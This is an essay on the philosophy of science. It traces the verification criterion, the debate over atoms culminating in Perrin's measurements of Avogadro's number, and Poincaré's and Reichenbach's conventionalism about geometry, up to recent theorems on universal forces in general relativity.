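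Carnap applied the same test to disputes about what is real. He imagined two geographers, a realist and an idealist, who map a mountain in Africa and agree about everything they observe. The realist adds that the mountain exists independently of anyone's sensations, and the idealist denies it. No observation could settle the question, so Carnap called their dispute a pseudoproblem. The mountain is real in the ordinary sense because it fits into the rest of our experience. By that standard, an atom can be as real as a mountain if statements about atoms reduce to statements about experience. The Circle therefore did not need to share Mach's hostility to atoms.

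### The trouble with verification

No experience can verify a universal law. "All copper expands when heated" covers every piece of copper that has ever existed or will exist, and people can heat only some of them. Under the strict criterion, the laws of physics are therefore meaningless, like Heidegger's sentence. Moritz Schlick, the leader of the Circle, replied that laws are rules for making predictions, not statements. But physicists sometimes find that a law is false, and a rule can't be true or false.

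The criterion also treats a sentence and its denial differently. A single copper sample that didn't expand when heated would verify "Some copper doesn't expand when heated", so that sentence is meaningful. Its denial is the universal law that all copper expands when heated, which is meaningless under the criterion. Yet the Vienna Circle held that the negation of a meaningless sentence is also meaningless.

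A. J. Ayer, who introduced English readers to the Circle's ideas in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), required only that experience could make a statement probable. He tried to make this exact by calling a statement meaningful if, together with other premises, it entails an observation that those premises don't entail by themselves. Any statement passes this test. For example, "The Nothing itself nothings" and the premise "If the Nothing itself nothings, the bell is ringing" together entail that the bell is ringing, which the premise alone doesn't entail.

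In his 1946 second edition, Ayer restricted which extra premises could be used. A statement is directly verifiable if it is an observation statement or if, together with observation statements, it entails another observation statement that they don't entail alone. A statement is indirectly verifiable if, together with premises that are themselves verifiable or true by definition, it entails a directly verifiable statement that those premises don't entail alone.

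The logician Alonzo Church defeated this version in a short review in 1949. Take three unrelated observation statements: the light is on (O₁), the bell is ringing (O₂) and the window is open (O₃). Let S be any sentence you like, and consider this compound:

(not-O₁ and O₂) or (O₃ and not-S)

Suppose the light is on. Then the first half of the compound is false, so the second half must be true, and the window is open. The compound has helped entail a new observation, so it is directly verifiable. Now suppose S is true. Then the second half is false, so the first half must be true, and the bell is ringing. S and a verifiable premise together entail an observation, so S is verifiable too. This fails only if the compound entails O₂ without S, and in that case not-S is directly verifiable. So for any sentence, either it or its negation passes Ayer's test.

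### Carnap's inductive logic

Carnap had given up complete verification by 1936, when he published the first part of "Testability and Meaning". He now asked only that observations could confirm a statement to some degree. He also stopped demanding that scientists define every term by observations. If "soluble" means "dissolves whenever anyone puts it in water", a wooden match that burned up yesterday without ever touching water counts as soluble, because it never failed to dissolve. Carnap proposed a weaker rule: if you put something in water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This rule leaves open whether the match was soluble.

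Hans Reichenbach, who led a related group in Berlin, thought probability should replace verification. One of his examples was a statement about the temperature inside the Sun. Physicists can't deduce that temperature from experience, but they can estimate it with some probability, and Reichenbach thought this was enough to give the statement meaning. Comte had ruled out knowing the temperatures of the stars as well as their chemistry. *Logical Positivism and Logical Empiricism* notes that Carnap at first doubted whether degrees of confirmation could be numbers, and that Reichenbach challenged him to produce a theory of his own.

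Carnap did so in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He wanted to calculate how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis from the logical relation between them, much as a logician works out whether one sentence follows from another. Imagine an urn of N balls, each of them red or white. Carnap's preferred method gives the same initial probability to every possible number of red balls, from none to N, and divides it equally among the arrangements that contain that number. If somebody then draws n balls and all are red, the results are:

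- probability that the next ball is red = (n + 1)/(n + 2)
- probability that all N balls are red = (n + 1)/(N + 1)

After 99 red balls from an urn of 999, the next one is red with a probability of about 0.99, but the probability that all 999 are red is only 0.1. For an urn of a million balls, the probability that all are red is 0.0001, and it approaches zero as the number of balls grows without limit, however many red balls we have drawn. A law that covers infinitely many cases therefore has probability zero both before and after the evidence.

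Carnap answered that people seldom need the whole law. An engineer wants to know whether this bridge will stand, and doesn't care about every bridge in the universe. So he proposed to rate a law by the probability that its next instance will conform to it. The odd result is that a refuted law can score almost as well as one that has never failed. If 99 of the first 100 balls are red and one is white, the law that all the balls are red is false, but the probability that the next ball is red is still 0.98.

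The starting probabilities are also hard to defend as pure logic. Carnap considered giving every arrangement of balls the same probability, but then the next ball would have an even chance of being red whatever had come before, and nobody could learn from experience. Jaakko Hintikka later devised methods that give universal laws a positive probability in an infinite domain, but only by assigning those laws a positive probability at the start. Carnap's formulas also use balls already drawn to predict more balls of the same kind, whereas the evidence for atoms came from specks that anyone with a microscope could watch, and the conclusion was about much smaller things that nobody had seen.

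### The case against atoms

John Dalton proposed his atomic theory in 1808 to explain why elements combine in fixed proportions. As van Fraassen (2008) recounts in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, chemists could measure the proportions but not the atoms. Water contains about eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. An oxygen atom therefore weighs eight times as much as a hydrogen atom if a water molecule has one of each, but sixteen times as much if the molecule has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. In 1814 the chemist William Wollaston complained that choices between such formulas were "purely theoretical".

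Amedeo Avogadro had suggested in 1811 that equal volumes of gases at the same temperature and pressure contain equal numbers of molecules, which would let chemists compare the weights of molecules by weighing the gases. But Jean-Baptiste Dumas's measurements on mercury and sulphur vapour clashed with the atomic weights chemists got in other ways, and in 1836 he said he would like to erase the word "atom" from chemistry. Van Fraassen points out that Dumas had been trying to improve the theory and gave up on it because the measurements conflicted, though people often quote his remark as a positivist's contempt for the invisible.

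Even when the weights did agree, chemists had only ratios. In his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter*, Perrin (1926) remarked that if every atom became a thousand times smaller, all the laws and formulae of chemistry would stay the same. Chemists lacked Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in a gram-molecule of a substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen. Physicists had estimated it from the kinetic theory, which holds that a gas consists of molecules in rapid motion. Their results ran from 40 × 10²² to 120 × 10²².

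The kinetic theory also wrongly predicted how much more heat it takes to warm a gas that is free to expand than one in a closed vessel. For molecules that are smooth hard balls, the ratio of the two amounts should be 5/3, or 1.67, but the measured ratio for common gases was about 1.4. If the molecules could also spin in every direction, the theory gave 1.33. James Clerk Maxwell, who had done as much as anyone to build the theory, said in 1860 that this result "overturns the whole hypothesis".

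Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the founders of physical chemistry, wanted to do without atoms and describe nature entirely in terms of energy. In an 1895 lecture he also objected that Newtonian mechanics allows any motion to run backwards, so if the world is only particles in motion, a tree could shrink back into a seed. The second law of thermodynamics, if it holds without exception, forbids this. Ludwig Boltzmann replied that the reverse process is possible but extremely improbable. Van Fraassen notes that Ostwald and his allies had to introduce new kinds of energy to deal with particular cases. These were unobservable too, so the dispute was not simply about whether to believe in unobservable things.

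### Grains in water

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw through his microscope that tiny particles in water never stop jiggling. The physicist Léon Gouy later ruled out the obvious explanations. The particles moved as much at night in the countryside as by day near a busy street, even when he cut the light a thousandfold. Neighbouring particles moved independently, so currents weren't carrying them along. That left the explanation that water molecules were hitting them unevenly from all sides.

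In *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality*, the French physicist Jean Perrin (1910) points out that anyone can watch a particle denser than water rise in it by itself, which takes work, and that the only source of that work is the heat of the water. Strictly read, the second law of thermodynamics forbids this. On Boltzmann's view, it should happen all the time to very small things and practically never to large ones.

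Perrin's main idea was to treat the particles as giant molecules. Air gets thinner with height because gravity pulls its molecules down while their motion spreads them out. If visible grains in water have the same average energy of motion as molecules, they should thin out in the same way, only over a fraction of a millimetre. The formula is

(RT/N) ln(n₀/n) = (4/3)πa³(Δ − δ)gh

Here n₀ and n are the concentrations of grains at two levels a height h apart, a is the radius of a grain, Δ and δ are the densities of the grain and the liquid, g is the acceleration due to gravity, T is the absolute temperature and R is the gas constant. Experimenters can measure all of these, so the equation gives N.

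The grains had to be the same size. Perrin made them from gamboge, a yellow paint made from tree sap, and sorted them in a centrifuge. After months of daily work, a kilogram of gamboge yielded a few tenths of a gram of usable grains. To count them, he covered most of the microscope's view with foil, leaving a needle hole through which he could see at most five or six grains, and noted the number at regular intervals. In his best series he counted 13,000 grains at four levels, each 30 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) above the last. The concentrations were in the proportions 100, 47, 22.6 and 12.

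These figures are enough to work out Avogadro's number. The grains had a radius of 0.212 micrometres, so each had a volume of about 4.0 × 10⁻²⁰ cubic metres. They were 206.7 kilograms per cubic metre denser than the water, so the weight of a grain in water was about 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons. Lifting it the 90 micrometres from the lowest level to the highest takes 7.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 20 °C, RT is about 2,437 joules, and the natural logarithm of 100/12 is 2.12. So

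N ≈ 2,437 × 2.12 / (7.3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7.1 × 10²³

Perrin published nearly the same value for Avogadro's number, 70.5 × 10²², which is about 17 per cent higher than the modern value of 60.2 × 10²².

Albert Einstein had found another route in 1905. The path of a grain is so jagged that nobody can measure its speed, so he asked how far it ends up from where it started. Grains diffuse through a liquid faster when the temperature is higher, and more slowly when they are larger or the liquid is thicker. Einstein worked out the rate and derived the mean square displacement along one direction in a time t, where η is the viscosity of the liquid:

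mean x² = (RT/N) × t/(3πηa)

A grain half a micrometre in radius, jiggling in water, should typically move about 7 micrometres along a given line in one minute. In four minutes it should move only twice as far, because many of its steps cancel out.

The first tests of Einstein's formula went badly, and Coko describes three failures in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*. The most damaging for Perrin was Victor Henri's. Henri filmed the grains in 1908 and concluded that the formula didn't apply to them. Perrin had already measured the height distribution and trusted the molecular explanation, so he suspected that Einstein had made an unjustified assumption. He and his students then tried the formula on grains whose radius they knew exactly, and it worked. In 1909, about 3,000 displacements gave the same value as the height distribution, 70.5 × 10²².

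That exact match was partly luck. Perrin's collaborator René Costantin later found that the glass walls of the cell slow nearby grains down, and by 1926 Perrin preferred values of 64 × 10²² from displacements and 68 × 10²² from heights.

Einstein also had a formula for how far a grain turns about an axis:

mean α² = (RT/N) × t/(4πηa³)

A sphere one micrometre wide turns about eight degrees in a hundredth of a second, too fast to follow. Bigger spheres turn much more slowly, because the formula for the rotation contains the cube of the radius. Perrin therefore made resin spheres 13 micrometres wide and suspended them in a urea solution to keep them from sinking. Some contained small bubbles that showed which way they were facing. About 200 rough measurements gave N as 65 × 10²². Nobody had known even roughly how fast such spheres should turn, so he could hardly have biased the result.

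### Thirteen values for one number

At the end of Perrin's *Atoms* (1916), the English translation of a book he had published in 1913, there is a list of thirteen values for N:

| Phenomenon | N (× 10²²) |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 |
| Height distribution of grains | 68.3 |
| Displacement of grains | 68.8 |
| Rotation of grains | 65 |
| Diffusion | 69 |
| Scattering of light near a fluid's critical point | 75 |
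| Blue of the sky | 60 (marked doubtful) |
| Light from a hot furnace | 64 |
| Charge on tiny spheres in a gas | 68 |
| Radioactivity: charge on the particles | 62.5 |
| Radioactivity: helium produced | 64 |
| Radioactivity: radium lost | 71 |
| Radioactivity: energy released | 60 |

The values run from 60 to 75 and average 66. One of the radioactive methods is simple enough to check. A gram of radium emits 34 billion helium atoms a second, or 1.07 × 10¹⁸ a year, and a year's helium fills 39 cubic millimetres. A gram-molecule of any gas under standard conditions fills 22.4 million cubic millimetres, so it must contain about 62 × 10²² atoms. The figure in the list is slightly higher, probably because it takes account of a similar experiment with polonium, which gave 65. This calculation doesn't depend on assumptions about jiggling grains.

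The thirteen methods are not all independent, however. Those based on grains assume that a grain has the same average energy as a molecule, and the four radioactive ones all depend on counting the same kind of particle. All but two of the values are also higher than the modern one. Still, light from a furnace and helium from radium have very little to do with each other, and without atoms there would be no reason to expect measurements of both to give the same number.

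Coko argues that the agreement also helped with Duhem's problem. Each method needed doubtful auxiliary assumptions, and none could have been convincing alone. Perrin reasoned that if these assumptions were badly wrong, they would be unlikely to all lead to the same number. He thought himself lucky that several other teams had worked at the same time as he did without knowing each other's results, because nobody could then accuse them of adjusting their figures to match.

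### What Perrin established

Perrin concluded that the real existence of molecules now had "a probability bordering on certainty", and most philosophers who have studied the case agree with him. Psillos puts the argument in Bayesian form. If the atomic hypothesis has a prior of only 0.1, and the agreement is a thousand times as probable with atoms as without them, the posterior is about 0.99. The prior can't be negligible, and Psillos thinks that Gouy and Perrin ensured this by eliminating other causes of the jiggling. The factor of a thousand is the weak point, because "there are no atoms" isn't a theory from which anyone can calculate the chance of agreement. An opponent could always say that some unknown law connects furnaces with grains, though no opponent had such a law to offer.

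Van Fraassen, the founder of constructive empiricism, reads the episode differently. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he argues that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they imply about observable things and events, past, present and future, is true. Accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing oneself to working with it, so someone who accepts atomic theory may remain agnostic about whether atoms exist. "Observable" here means observable by human beings without instruments. The moons of Jupiter count, because an astronaut could go and look at them, but molecules don't.

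Critics object that the line between naked eyes, spectacles and microscopes is too blurred to matter so much. Van Fraassen usually answers that a vague distinction can still have clear cases on both sides. It is harder to justify limiting belief to empirical adequacy, because that belief also goes far beyond the evidence. A theory is empirically adequate only if it is right about all observable events, including countless events that nobody will ever see. He admits this, but says that his dispute with realists is about what science aims at, not how much the evidence proves.

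In his account of Perrin, van Fraassen borrows two requirements from the mathematician Hermann Weyl. For each quantity in a theory, scientists must be able, under some conditions, to determine its value from measurements interpreted with the theory's help. If they can measure it in several ways, the results must agree. The masses and numbers of molecules had failed these requirements for a century. Perrin's measurements met them, and van Fraassen sees this as Perrin's real achievement. Perrin took it for granted that matter is made of particles, and he used a model of molecules as hard elastic balls that physicists already knew was wrong.

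This explains well why the measurements were so important, including to people like Dumas who had nothing against invisible things. It is less convincing about Perrin's intentions. Chen and Hricko, in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*, draw on Psillos's work to show how Perrin's views changed. In 1901 he called the choice between continuous and discontinuous matter a question of taste. Ten years later, in an article entitled "The reality of molecules", he argued that the experiments had settled it. Van Fraassen replies that working scientists don't distinguish between a true theory and one that points physics in a good direction. But Perrin seems to have made that distinction in 1901, when he thought the hypothesis useful but unproven.

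Chen and Hricko take a position between these two. They argue that separate things can be counted, so if an experiment shows how many of something there are in a given amount of matter, we have good reason to think that separate things are there. They conclude that Perrin established that matter consists of unobservable particles with definite weights. He did not establish the kinetic theory or Einstein's theory of Brownian movement, because he used those theories to do the counting, and a count can't confirm the theories used to produce it.

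The first half of this seems right, and it explains how Perrin could be right about atoms while using a false picture of them. The second half goes too far. Perrin and his collaborators varied the viscosity of the liquid by a factor of 125 and the size of the grains by a factor of 70,000 (presumably by volume). If Einstein's formula had been wrong about how displacement depends on size or viscosity, their values of N would have drifted as they changed the conditions. The values stayed between 55 × 10²² and 72 × 10²², a spread that measurement error could explain. That is evidence for Einstein's formula, whatever the correct value of N. Trusting a count also seems to require believing that the method of counting works.

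### Did Ostwald abandon positivism?

Ostwald dropped his opposition to atomism before most of the thirteen values were available. In a preface dated November 1908 he wrote that recent results "justify the most cautious scientist in now speaking of the experimental proof" of atoms. He cited J. J. Thomson's work isolating and counting electrically charged particles in gases, and the agreement between Brownian movement and the kinetic theory, which he credited mainly to Perrin.

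Ostwald gave the kind of reason that a positivist should accept. He had said that atoms contributed nothing that experiments could check. Experimenters then carried out such a check, and he changed his mind in print. If positivism is the rule that scientists may accept only what they can test by observation, Ostwald followed it. He also did what a standard empiricist should do by giving up a picture of the world when the evidence went against it.

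But positivists also held that the content of a scientific claim is limited to what it implies about observations, and Ostwald's conversion is harder to reconcile with that. Perrin showed how to read his own results this way. Each of the thirteen methods gives an equation containing N, and eliminating N leaves twelve equations between observable quantities. With one of them, for example, a physicist could measure the yellow light from a furnace of molten iron and predict how fast specks will spread through water. A strict positivist could accept all twelve equations and claim nothing more, but Ostwald also said that matter is made of grains.

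Mach never accepted atoms in print. When Max Planck attacked his views, Mach replied in 1910 that if belief in atoms was so essential to physics, he would give up thinking like a physicist. He was entitled to doubt that atoms were real, but he could no longer say they were useless to physics. Perrin warned that it would be a mistake to drop the molecules once physicists had the twelve equations, since nobody could have found those equations without them. A physicist who had followed Mach's advice in 1900 would have avoided a risky belief, but would also have had no reason to look for a connection between the radiation from a furnace and the grains in a drop of yellow paint.

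## The geometry of space and conventionalism

When Perrin counted grains at four levels in a drop of water, he assumed, as anyone would, that a micrometre at the bottom of the drop was as long as a micrometre at the top. The only way to check this is to carry a ruler from one level to the other, which works only if the ruler doesn't change length on the way. A second ruler wouldn't help, because if both changed in the same proportion they would still agree.

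Henri Poincaré, one of the leading mathematicians of his day, based a philosophy of geometry on this difficulty. In 1880 he had used non-Euclidean geometry, which most mathematicians then regarded as pure speculation, to solve a problem about differential equations.

### Three geometries

Euclid assumed that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any point outside it. In the early nineteenth century Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai separately worked out a geometry with many such parallels. In their geometry the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, by an amount proportional to the triangle's area. Bernhard Riemann developed a third geometry, in which there are no parallels and the angles add up to more than 180 degrees, as they do on a globe, where a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator can have three right angles.

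In an 1891 essay, Poincaré showed that Lobachevsky's geometry is as consistent as Euclid's. He wrote a dictionary that translates Lobachevsky's terms into Euclid's, in which "line", for example, means a circle that meets a fixed plane at right angles. Every theorem of Lobachevsky's then becomes a theorem of Euclid's about circles and spheres, so a contradiction in one geometry would also be a contradiction in the other. Poincaré later included the essay in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), and *Poincaré on non-Euclidean geometry* reprints it.

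On the question of which geometry describes our space, Poincaré rejected Immanuel Kant's view that we know the axioms independently of experience. If we did, he argued, nobody could conceive of an alternative geometry, yet Lobachevsky had built one. He also did not think that experiments could establish the axioms, because experimenters work with solid bodies and rays of light, not with ideal lines. If geometry were a theory of solid bodies, it would already be false, since every real solid bends and expands a little.

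Poincaré concluded that the axioms of geometry are conventions, or "definitions in disguise". He compared asking whether Euclid's geometry is true to asking whether the metric system is true. In his view, experience helps us choose a geometry only by showing which one is most convenient.

Suppose astronomers measure a vast triangle of light rays and find that its angles add up to less than 180 degrees. They could conclude that space is Lobachevskian, or that space is Euclidean and light doesn't travel in straight lines. This is Duhem's problem again, because the measurement tests a geometry together with a theory of light and doesn't show which to change.

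People easily confuse Poincaré's position with the truism that we can use words as we like. Roberts (2025), in *The Conventionality of Geometry Is Merely Incomplete*, gives the example of somebody who holds up a wiggly ruler and calls a line "straight" if it matches. This freedom isn't specific to geometry. Poincaré's comparison with the metric system unfortunately makes his view sound like this truism. But the astronomers' two options are different theories about light, however anyone defines "straight".

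Poincaré's contemporary Édouard Le Roy proposed that all of science is convention and that laws of nature are simply definitions. Poincaré disagreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henri Poincaré* (2013), he counted geometry and the basic principles of mechanics, such as the law of inertia, as conventions, but thought that most of physics consists of generalisations that experiments can overturn. He also denied that his conventions were arbitrary. Scientists promote a law of mechanics to a principle by decree, but they do so because experiments have confirmed it well.

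### A world that gets colder towards the edge

In *Science and Hypothesis*, Poincaré imagined a world inside a large sphere of radius R. At a distance r from the centre, the absolute temperature is proportional to R² − r², so it falls to absolute zero at the boundary. Every object, including the inhabitants' own bodies, expands and contracts in proportion to the temperature, whatever it is made of, and adjusts instantly as it moves.

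Let the sphere have a radius of 100 metres, and give the inhabitants rods that are one metre long at the centre. At a distance r, a rod is 1 − r²/100² metres long. Adding up the rods laid end to end from the centre gives

number of rods = 50 ln((100 + r)/(100 − r))

The table compares what we would say, looking in from outside, with what the inhabitants would measure.

| Our distance from the centre (m) | Length of a rod there (m) | Rods from the centre | Rods round the circle | Circumference ÷ radius |
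|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 10.0 | 63.5 | 6.33 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 54.9 | 419 | 7.63 |
| 90 | 0.19 | 147 | 2,976 | 20.2 |
| 99 | 0.02 | 265 | 31,258 | 118 |

In Euclid's geometry, the last column would be 2π, or about 6.28, in every row. The figures in the table instead match Lobachevsky's geometry for circles of those sizes. The inhabitants would also think their world infinite, because their steps shrink as they walk outwards and they never reach the edge.

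The inhabitants could not detect the error with light, because Poincaré gave the space a refractive index inversely proportional to R² − r². Light slows down by the same factor as the rods shrink, so the time it takes along any path is proportional to the number of rods that would fit along it. Since light takes the quickest path, it also takes the path with the fewest rods. The inhabitants call this path a straight line, although we would call it an arc of a circle.

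So this world can be described either as an infinite Lobachevskian space in which rods keep their length, or as a Euclidean ball 200 metres across in which temperature distorts everything. Poincaré thought that the inhabitants would find the first description more convenient and that visitors from Earth, brought up on Euclid, would keep the second.

### Universal forces

Real heat would be detectable because brass expands more than wood and an insulated ruler would hardly shrink at all. Poincaré avoided this problem by assuming that all materials react alike.

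Hans Reichenbach, who wanted to replace verification with probability, turned this assumption into a general recipe in 1928. He called a force "universal" if it affects all materials in the same way, and pointed out that a temperature field of that kind would be no different from a geometry. He then stated what he called theorem θ: whatever geometry our instruments reveal, we may say that the real geometry is any other one we choose, provided we add a universal force that distorts the instruments by the right amount. As an equation:

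g = g′ + F

Here g is the rule our instruments give for the squared distance between neighbouring points, g′ is the rule in the geometry we have chosen, and F is the universal force. In Poincaré's world, 50 metres from the centre, a step we call one metre takes 1/0.75 = 1.33 rods. The squared distance is 1.78 by the inhabitants' rule and 1 by Euclid's, so F is 0.78 there and zero at the centre.

Reichenbach proposed that physicists set such forces to zero by definition and then determine the geometry of the world by measurement. Only the first step is a convention. He gave no proof of theorem θ, however. Mulder (2025), in *Conventionalism in general relativity*, suggests that Reichenbach extrapolated from Poincaré's translations between the three classical geometries.

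### Einstein's lecture

Albert Einstein discussed Poincaré's view in a lecture in Berlin in January 1921. In *Geometry and Experience*, Einstein (1922) distinguished two things that people call geometry. Axiomatic geometry is a system of deductions from axioms, and by itself it does not describe real objects. Adding the claim that solid bodies can fit together as Euclid's figures do gives what he called practical geometry, a branch of physics that measurements can show to be wrong.

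Einstein said he could not have formulated the theory of relativity without this second conception. He had considered measuring a rotating disc with rods. According to special relativity, a moving rod contracts along its direction of motion, so rods laid round the rim contract but rods laid along a radius do not. If the rim moves at 60 per cent of the speed of light, each rod on it shrinks to 0.8 of its length. This means 1.25 times as many rods fit round the rim, and the measured circumference divided by the diameter is 3.93 instead of 3.14. Somebody who insisted on Euclidean geometry would attribute this result to the distortion of the rods. Einstein instead accepted the measurements as describing the geometry and gave up Euclidean geometry for rotating observers, which he called the decisive step towards general relativity.

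He then stated Poincaré's position in symbols. Geometry (G) predicts nothing about real things without physical laws (P), so only the sum G + P is "subject to the control of experience". We may choose G freely, and part of P as well, as long as we adjust the rest of P so that the sum agrees with experience.

Einstein thought that Poincaré was right in the long run, because rods and clocks are made of atoms and a finished physics would explain their behaviour instead of assuming it. But in 1921 nobody could calculate from first principles how long a metal rod should be, so physicists had to treat rods and clocks as basic. Practical geometry assumes that two rods or clocks that agree once will agree whenever they meet again, wherever they have been in the meantime. Physicists had some evidence for this, since atoms of one element emit light at the same sharp frequencies whatever their histories.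 Einstein therefore held that, for the time being, the geometry of the world was an empirical question.

This compromise is sensible, but it does not refute Poincaré's argument. The spectral lines show that atomic clocks agree with one another, but the clocks would also agree if something universal affected them all alike.

### Did general relativity refute Poincaré?

Poincaré wrote that Euclidean geometry "is, and will remain, the most convenient". In 1915, three years after his death, Einstein completed general relativity, in which matter and energy curve spacetime, and a planet orbits the Sun because it follows the straightest available path, with no force pulling it. Space is also slightly curved, so the Earth's radius should be about a millimetre and a half longer than Euclid's geometry allows for a sphere with its surface area. After astronomers had tested the theory on Mercury's orbit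 and on starlight passing the Sun, most physicists adopted it, including its curved geometry.

General relativity uses geometries of a kind that Poincaré knew about but set aside. Riemann had described an infinite number of geometries in which curvature varies from place to place. In most of these, a rigid figure can't move without changing shape, and Poincaré thought geometry was about the free movement of rigid figures.

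The philosopher Michael Friedman argued in 1983 that the metric of spacetime, the rule for distances in it, is not a matter of "arbitrary choice or convention". As Roberts explains, Friedman relied on a principle of parsimony that had helped physicists develop relativity. Einstein had dropped absolute rest because no experiment could detect it. A Euclidean geometry hidden behind a universal force is undetectable too, so physicists should drop it for the same reason.

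Conventionalists can reply that Poincaré made two claims: that no geometry is truer than another, and that physicists would always find Euclid's the most convenient. The second was wrong, but the first doesn't depend on it. Poincaré called Euclid's geometry the simplest "in itself", just as a first-degree polynomial is simpler than a second-degree one. But physicists use a geometry together with physical laws, and it is the combination that should be simple. To keep Euclid's geometry after 1915, they would have needed a field that shrinks rods, slows clocks and bends light by exactly the amounts that make the field undetectable. A conventionalist who compared whole systems would therefore also have switched to curved spacetime.

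This is a good reply, but it changes Poincaré's advice. Einstein took Poincaré to mean that physicists should change their physical laws before they give up Euclidean geometry. On the amended view, they need not change the laws first.

Friedman and the amended conventionalist now disagree only about whether simplicity is a sign of truth, and no measurement of rods, clocks or planets will settle that. Both would have chosen the same theory in 1915. Friedman would say that physicists had discovered something about spacetime, while the conventionalist would say they had found a better way of describing what rods, clocks and planets do.

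General relativity creates a different problem for Poincaré, this time with his ordering of the sciences. On Friedman's reading (which other scholars dispute), he thought that physicists must settle on a geometry before they can state any laws of motion. In general relativity they can't do this, because the geometry depends on where the matter is, so they have to work out both together.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a long-standing consensus that conventionalism about distances doesn't fit general relativity, but also several recent attempts to revive conventionalism. Much of the recent debate is about whether the universal forces Reichenbach needed exist, a mathematical question he skipped.

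### Two theorems about universal forces

Weatherall and Manchak (2013), in *The Geometry of Conventionality*, asked whether the compensating force could be a force in the ordinary sense. An ordinary force is proportional to the acceleration it causes. They also required the compensating force to come from a field like the electromagnetic field, where the field's value at a point and the particle's velocity determine the force, which is linear in the velocity.

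In Newtonian physics, the geometry of spacetime is partly conventional. Rules for measuring durations, and distances at a single moment, don't determine which motions count as unaccelerated. We can say that a falling apple accelerates through flat spacetime because gravity pulls it, or that it moves freely through curved spacetime. Weatherall and Manchak proved that, with durations and distances held fixed, any compatible standard of unaccelerated motion can be combined with exactly one force field of the required kind to reproduce the observed paths. This makes the curvature of spacetime conventional but not the length of rods, so the result is related to Poincaré's claim but not the same.

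In general relativity the metric fixes the standard of unaccelerated motion, so nobody can change that standard and leave the metric alone. Weatherall and Manchak considered new metrics that multiply all distances and times at each point by some factor Ω, which is what Poincaré's temperature does to rods. If a particle is falling freely according to the old metric, its acceleration according to the new one is

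a = [ξ(ξ · ∇Ω) − ∇Ω] / Ω³

where ξ is the particle's velocity in spacetime and ∇Ω is the rate at which the factor changes from place to place. Now take three particles passing through the same point, the third with a velocity proportional to the sum of the other two. If the force is linear in velocity, the force on the third particle must be the sum of the other two forces, multiplied by the same constant. The formula breaks this rule, because ξ appears twice in the first term and not at all in the second. So unless Ω is the same everywhere, no field of the required kind will do the job.

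They also found a fault in Reichenbach's own recipe. Suppose Ω is exactly 1 along some line but different on either side. The two metrics agree on the line, so F is zero there. Yet a particle moving freely along the line according to the old metric is accelerating according to the new one, so F would have to push the particle where F is zero.

Weatherall and Manchak showed that conventionalism requires a more complicated force field in general relativity than in Newton's theory. They don't claim to have refuted it, since a field in which the force depends quadratically on velocity can always compensate for the choice of geometry. They also point out that anyone prepared to invent enough, even an evil demon, can treat any fact as a convention.

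### What the theorems rule out

Patrick Dürr and Yemima Ben-Menahem objected in 2022 that these conditions were too strict to be fair to conventionalists. Reichenbach needed only some universal effect on instruments, and Rudolf Carnap had already suggested "effect" as a better word than "force". Another complaint is about the choice of metrics. Multiplying a metric by Ω leaves the paths of light unchanged, but *Space-time Philosophy Reconstructed via Massive Nordström Scalar Gravities* (2015) argues that Reichenbach's equation can be applied to those paths as well.

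Tasdan and Thébault (2023), in *Spacetime Conventionalism Revisited*, accept the proof and use it to work out which assumption a conventionalist should give up. They consider five new versions of conventionalism and reject three. In one of the remaining two, the conventional choice is which fields in general relativity count as changing according to laws, a very different question from whether space is Euclidean.

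Mulder thinks the two sides have been arguing about different claims. Reichenbach's theorem θ is that any geometry can replace any other. A weaker claim is that every geometry has at least one rival that fits the same observations. A single counterexample refutes the first claim, and Weatherall and Manchak gave many. Allowing more kinds of geometry doesn't help Reichenbach, because the counterexamples remain. He can avoid the refutation only by giving up the requirement that universal forces behave like ordinary ones, and Mulder thinks he would have done so. The 2013 proof doesn't refute the weaker claim, since a rival might exist among the metrics that Weatherall and Manchak left out.

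Roberts tries to close that gap with a proof that covers every alternative metric. If an ordinary force could compensate for the change of metric, the same motions would have to be free under both metrics, and the force would be zero. Mulder replies that this isn't strictly a stronger version of Weatherall and Manchak's theorem, because Roberts measures a particle's velocity with the old metric's clocks and they used the new one's. The objection is correct but narrow, and it does little to help anyone who wants to keep Euclidean geometry by positing ordinary forces.

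Another way to keep Euclidean geometry is to add dimensions. The mathematician John Nash proved that any curved space fits, with all its distances intact, inside a flat space with enough extra dimensions. We could then say that space is Euclidean and that we live on a curved surface within it. Roberts objects that we would have to explain why the other dimensions are hidden, why the surface has this shape, and what laws hold away from it. In the 1920s the Kaluza–Klein theory added one dimension and gave laws for it, from which both gravity and electromagnetism follow. But once a theory has such laws, the extra dimension is part of what it claims about the world and is no longer a convention.

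### Torsion instead of curvature

Physicists have a working alternative to curved spacetime, called teleparallel gravity. It makes the same predictions as general relativity but attributes gravity to torsion.

Suppose an arrow on the Earth's equator points north. We carry it to the North Pole, down another meridian to the equator, and back along the equator to where it started, without ever turning it. It no longer points north, and this change reveals the curvature of the surface. But we could adopt another rule and say that an arrow keeps its direction as long as its compass bearing stays the same. By this rule, an arrow carried around any loop that avoids the poles comes back unchanged, so there is no curvature.

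Suppose two people start at the same point at 60 degrees north. One walks 1,000 kilometres north and then 1,000 kilometres east, and the other walks the same distances east and then north. They end up about 280 kilometres apart, because the circles of latitude are smaller further north. Their routes don't form a closed figure, and this failure to close is torsion. The Earth and all the distances on it are the same in both descriptions, and only the rule for comparing directions in different places has changed.

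Teleparallel gravity does the same for spacetime. It keeps the distances and times of general relativity but changes the rule for comparing directions, so that curvature is zero everywhere and torsion is not. Mulder points out that torsion doesn't count as a force in Weatherall and Manchak's sense, because its effect on a particle is quadratic in the particle's velocity. In a third version, curvature and torsion are both zero, and lengths change when we move them from place to place by the theory's rule.

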